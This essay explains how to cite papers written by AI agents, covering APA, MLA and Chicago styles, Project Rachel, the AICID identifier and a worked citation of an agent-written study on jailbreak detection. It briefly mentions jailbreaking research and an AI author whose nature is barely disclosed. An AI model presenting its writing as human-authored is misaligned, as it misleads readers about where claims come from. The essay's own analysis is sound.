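Conferences have paid more attention to what authors write than to what they cite. NeurIPS (2026) requires papers in its position paper track to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. This rule covers only the submission's own text, so authors could still cite papers by agents. ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited works that don't exist. Citing an agent's paper that exists would not break that rule, regardless of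 the paper's quality.

### Citing a chatbot's reply

Most of the detailed advice on citing AI is about chatbot conversations. A reader who types the same question as the researcher may get a different answer, and can't see the original without a link. The main style guides differ in how they handle this.

American Psychological Association (APA) style has had a format for citing individual AI chats since September 2025. Oklahoma State University Library's *AI in Academic Research and Writing* gives the template: the AI company as author, the date, the title of the chat, a description such as "Generative AI chat", the tool or model, and a link. APA treats a chat as the output of an algorithm and credits the algorithm's maker. As UBC Library explains, APA does not count a chat as a personal communication, because no person created it.

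The Modern Language Association (MLA) doesn't treat the tool as an author, so an MLA entry begins with a description of the prompt. St. Charles Community College's *MLA AI* quotes an update asking writers to include the model's name or number and, preferably, a stable link to the conversation. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* says that naming the tool in the text is enough in most writing, but it suggests a note with the date and a shared link for a research article. According to Okanagan College Library, Chicago style does not normally put chats in the bibliography.

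| Style | Who is in the author position? | In the reference list? | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA | The AI company | Yes | To the chat |
| MLA | Nobody | Yes | To the chat if possible, otherwise to the tool |
| Chicago | The developer, if the chat is listed | Not normally | Public link needed if listed |

A link to the chat shows what the chatbot wrote but doesn't establish that it was right. If the chatbot mentions a paper, the author should read that paper and cite it instead of the chatbot.

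These forms don't suit an archived paper. Under APA's form for chats, *The Consistency Confound* would be credited to Google and Anthropic, whose models did most of the work, although Trehan and Chopra ran the project. The paper has a title, a date and a fixed text, so the ordinary form for a conference paper works much better. But that form has no place to say that an agent wrote the paper, so whoever cites it has to add this.

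### Project Rachel

Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal wanted to know whether academics and indexes would treat an AI as an ordinary scholar. They named their invented author Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and made sure no real person published under that name in the same field. They limited its papers to topics such as publishing ethics and the detection of AI-written text, because mistakes in medicine or natural science could hurt people.

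Journals and preprint servers would not accept an AI author, so the team posted the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar indexed them. The first appeared on 11 March 2025. Monperrus and colleagues report more than ten papers between March and October. Elsewhere they give 13, and their list, which runs into November, has 16.

The invitation to review for *PeerJ Computer Science* came on 16 August. Ten days later, the first documented citation appeared in a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. In November, the AI search engine Perplexity ranked one of the papers as its top source on journals' policies towards AI-generated content. Monperrus and colleagues take this partly as recognition of the paper's value, but they also suggest it may simply have ranked first because few web pages cover the subject. Someone who asked Perplexity about these policies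 could have received an AI-generated summary of an AI-generated paper.

A citation in a student thesis is weak evidence that scholars will accept an AI author. The project better shows how readers can miss a disclosure. The first page of So (2025), in *Publisher Guidelines on AI-Assisted Scholarly Writing*, gives a human-looking name and an email address. The words "AI scientist" appear only in a short biography on the tenth page, after the conclusion, and the paper names neither the model nor the people who ran it. Someone who copies a reference from the Google Scholar profile would pass on an ordinary name.

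Monperrus and colleagues themselves cite this paper as a source on publishers' rules. Their entry gives the name, title, year and DOI, as it would for a human author. Readers can learn who Rachel So is from the report but not from the entry alone.

The paper also shows why an agent's sources are worth checking. It gives the number of publishers covered as eleven but names nine. It attributes to the ACM a sentence saying that authors' tasks "can only be attributed to and performed by humans", but in the Usher Institute's collection of policies, that sentence is in Elsevier's. A demand for "rigorous human review prior to submission", which the paper attributes to Taylor & Francis, is in Sage's. Publishers borrow wording and revise their policies, so these attributions may not be mistakes, but it is safer to check the original before quoting either policy from this paper. Its main conclusion,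 that publishers refuse to list AI systems as authors, matches the policies in the collection.

Two of the project's three researchers have since proposed a remedy. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) describes an identifier for AI authors, similar to an ORCID. Each public record would list the model and its version, the creation date and the human operator's ORCID. Publishers would add the identifier to a paper's metadata so that an index could mark the author as an AI.

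This would solve the problem with Rachel So's profile if people used it. But the operator decides whether a new model needs a new identifier, so the same one could cover papers by quite different systems. Vidal and Monperrus also suggest that publishers could use the identifier to reject AI-authored manuscripts automatically, which would give people a good reason not to register. The system is an early prototype, so for now the person citing a paper has to supply the information.

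### Who has cited agents' papers?

Most known citations of agent-written papers are by people who study agents. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, cite three papers from their own conference. There seems to be no documented case of an alignment researcher knowingly relying on an agent-written paper as evidence. Such citations may still exist unnoticed, because a researcher who cites *Tempest* for its jailbreaking method credits Zhou and Arel, not the agent Zochi.

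The closest well-known case is a paper that lists the model Claude Opus as an author, under the name "C. Opus". In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on puzzles above a certain complexity. Opus and Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse mainly reflected flaws in the experiments, such as limits on how much the models could write. Less than two weeks later, another paper's abstract called the reply a "compelling critique", as quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025).

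Lawsen meant the paper as a joke. The Decoder reports that Lawsen described it as full of errors and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, also mentions multiple mathematical errors. Those who took the paper seriously had not checked the mathematics, even though an AI was listed as its first author.

Lawsen supplied the main idea and ran the experiments, according to a later version of the paper (Lawsen, 2025), which names only Lawsen as an author. A note explains that Lawsen thought Claude had contributed enough to be first author, but that arXiv's policies did not allow it. "Opus and Lawsen (2025)" and "Lawsen (2025)" are therefore versions of the same paper, and including the version number in the reference avoids confusion.

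### A worked citation

Suppose an alignment researcher is writing about how to detect jailbreaks and wants to use *The Consistency Confound*. The reference entry could look like this:

> [Byline as published] (2025). *The Consistency Confound*. Agents4Science. [Permanent link to the version read.] Agent-generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code [model version]; project run by Trehan and Chopra; accepted after review by three AI systems and one person.

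The byline should come from the paper itself, because Trehan and Chopra's reference list names only Trehan. Readers can use the model versions to look up how often those models make mistakes, and the people's names to find out whom to ask. The review status matters because readers could otherwise take "accepted at Agents4Science" to mean that a panel of human experts reviewed the paper. The last part of the entry can go in a footnote if the journal has no room for it. Anything else the researcher needs to do depends on how they use the paper.

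The researcher may want to cite the work as evidence that semantic entropy is a poor way to detect jailbreaks. Before relying on the reported miss rates, they should trace the figures to the stored outputs, confirm that they come from the right experiment, and rerun at least one of the tests. They then have to decide whether a prompt the model refused should count as a miss, since the conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

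The researcher could then write, "An agent-generated study found that a semantic-entropy detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks on Llama and Qwen models. We repeated the Llama test and found a similar rate, counting refused prompts as misses." The entry should also link to the code and data. A researcher who has not repeated the test should say so, and the paper's main argument should not depend on the result. The Alignment Journal, for one, would hold the researcher responsible for any mistake carried over from the study.

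If the researcher cites the work only **as the source of an idea**, such as the explanation that well-aligned models refuse in such similar words that the detector mistakes attacks for safe prompts, then who thought of it first matters much more than the exact percentages. The agents generated ideas by combining pairs of existing papers, so the researcher should read the two papers behind this idea and search for earlier versions of the explanation.

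If the researcher doesn't find the idea in the human papers, a sentence such as "The term 'consistency confound' and the explanation behind it come from an agent-generated paper" gives proper credit. If one of the human papers already contains the idea, that paper needs its own entry and should come first, but the researcher can still cite the agents' paper for the name.

The researcher might instead cite the text as an object of study, to examine how agents describe their own failures, and would then need to know who wrote the words. People had the published text revised to tone down optimistic claims, so it is a poor sample of how the agents write on their own. The early drafts or execution logs would be much better, if Trehan and Chopra have kept them and will share them.

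The text could say, "We examined the agents' first draft, before people asked for changes." The reference entry should identify that draft, not the conference version, and include its date and a permanent link. A researcher who can access only the published paper should describe it as edited.

A journal that strictly applied the ICMJE's sentence about primary sources might object to citing the paper as evidence. Citing it as an object of study should be easier to defend, because a study of agents' writing has to refer to some of that writing.

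### Agent papers citing agent papers

The main objection to citing agents' work is that mistakes could spread from one agent-written paper to the next. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) warns that AI-generated surveys might cite each other, making poor work more visible while better papers get overlooked. On AgentRxiv, agents already build on one another's reports by design.

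A claim can change slightly each time a paper repeats it. Suppose each paper in a chain has a 10% chance of misstating the previous paper's claim. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the claim is still accurate after five steps is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Human papers have the same problem, but agents could write a chain in an afternoon that might take people ten years.

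Repetition can also make one result look like several. If five papers cite the same experiment, a hurried reader may count six sources instead of one. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same invalid reference in as many as 16 papers, and argues that each new citation makes it look more credible. That finding concerns invalid references, not real papers by agents, but a false claim from an agent's paper could gain credibility in the same way.

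Monperrus and colleagues respond to a version of this objection by arguing that their project, with fewer than 15 papers and a handful of citations, is trivial compared with predatory journals and groups of authors who cite each other to raise their counts. This is a fair defence of one experiment. It would be much less convincing if a thousand people each created a Rachel So, and it doesn't help a student who cites one of the papers without realising that AI generated it.

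The better reply is that leaving out the citation does not stop an agent's mistakes from spreading. Suppose a researcher repeats a mistaken claim from an agent's paper without citing it. The next author will see a human's claim and may trust it more. If someone later finds the mistake in the agent's paper, nobody will know that the human's paper has it too. Monperrus and colleagues compare hidden AI authorship to ghostwriting because both mislead readers about where ideas came from. Using an agent's idea without citing it misleads them in the same way.

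This is a reason to cite the agents' papers that an author has used, not to add more of them to a reference list. To keep chains short, an author can trace a claim back to the original experiment, dataset or proof, check it there, and cite that. The author should cite a later paper in the chain only for what it added. If all five papers lead back to one untested report by an agent, the author should cite only that report and tell readers it is untested.

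Authors will probably have to do most of this checking themselves. In *GhostCite*'s survey of researchers, 91.5% held authors alone responsible for the accuracy of citations, and 74.5% thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors. About 70% supported automated checks. Software can confirm that each paper in a chain exists, but that won't reveal an error in the first one.
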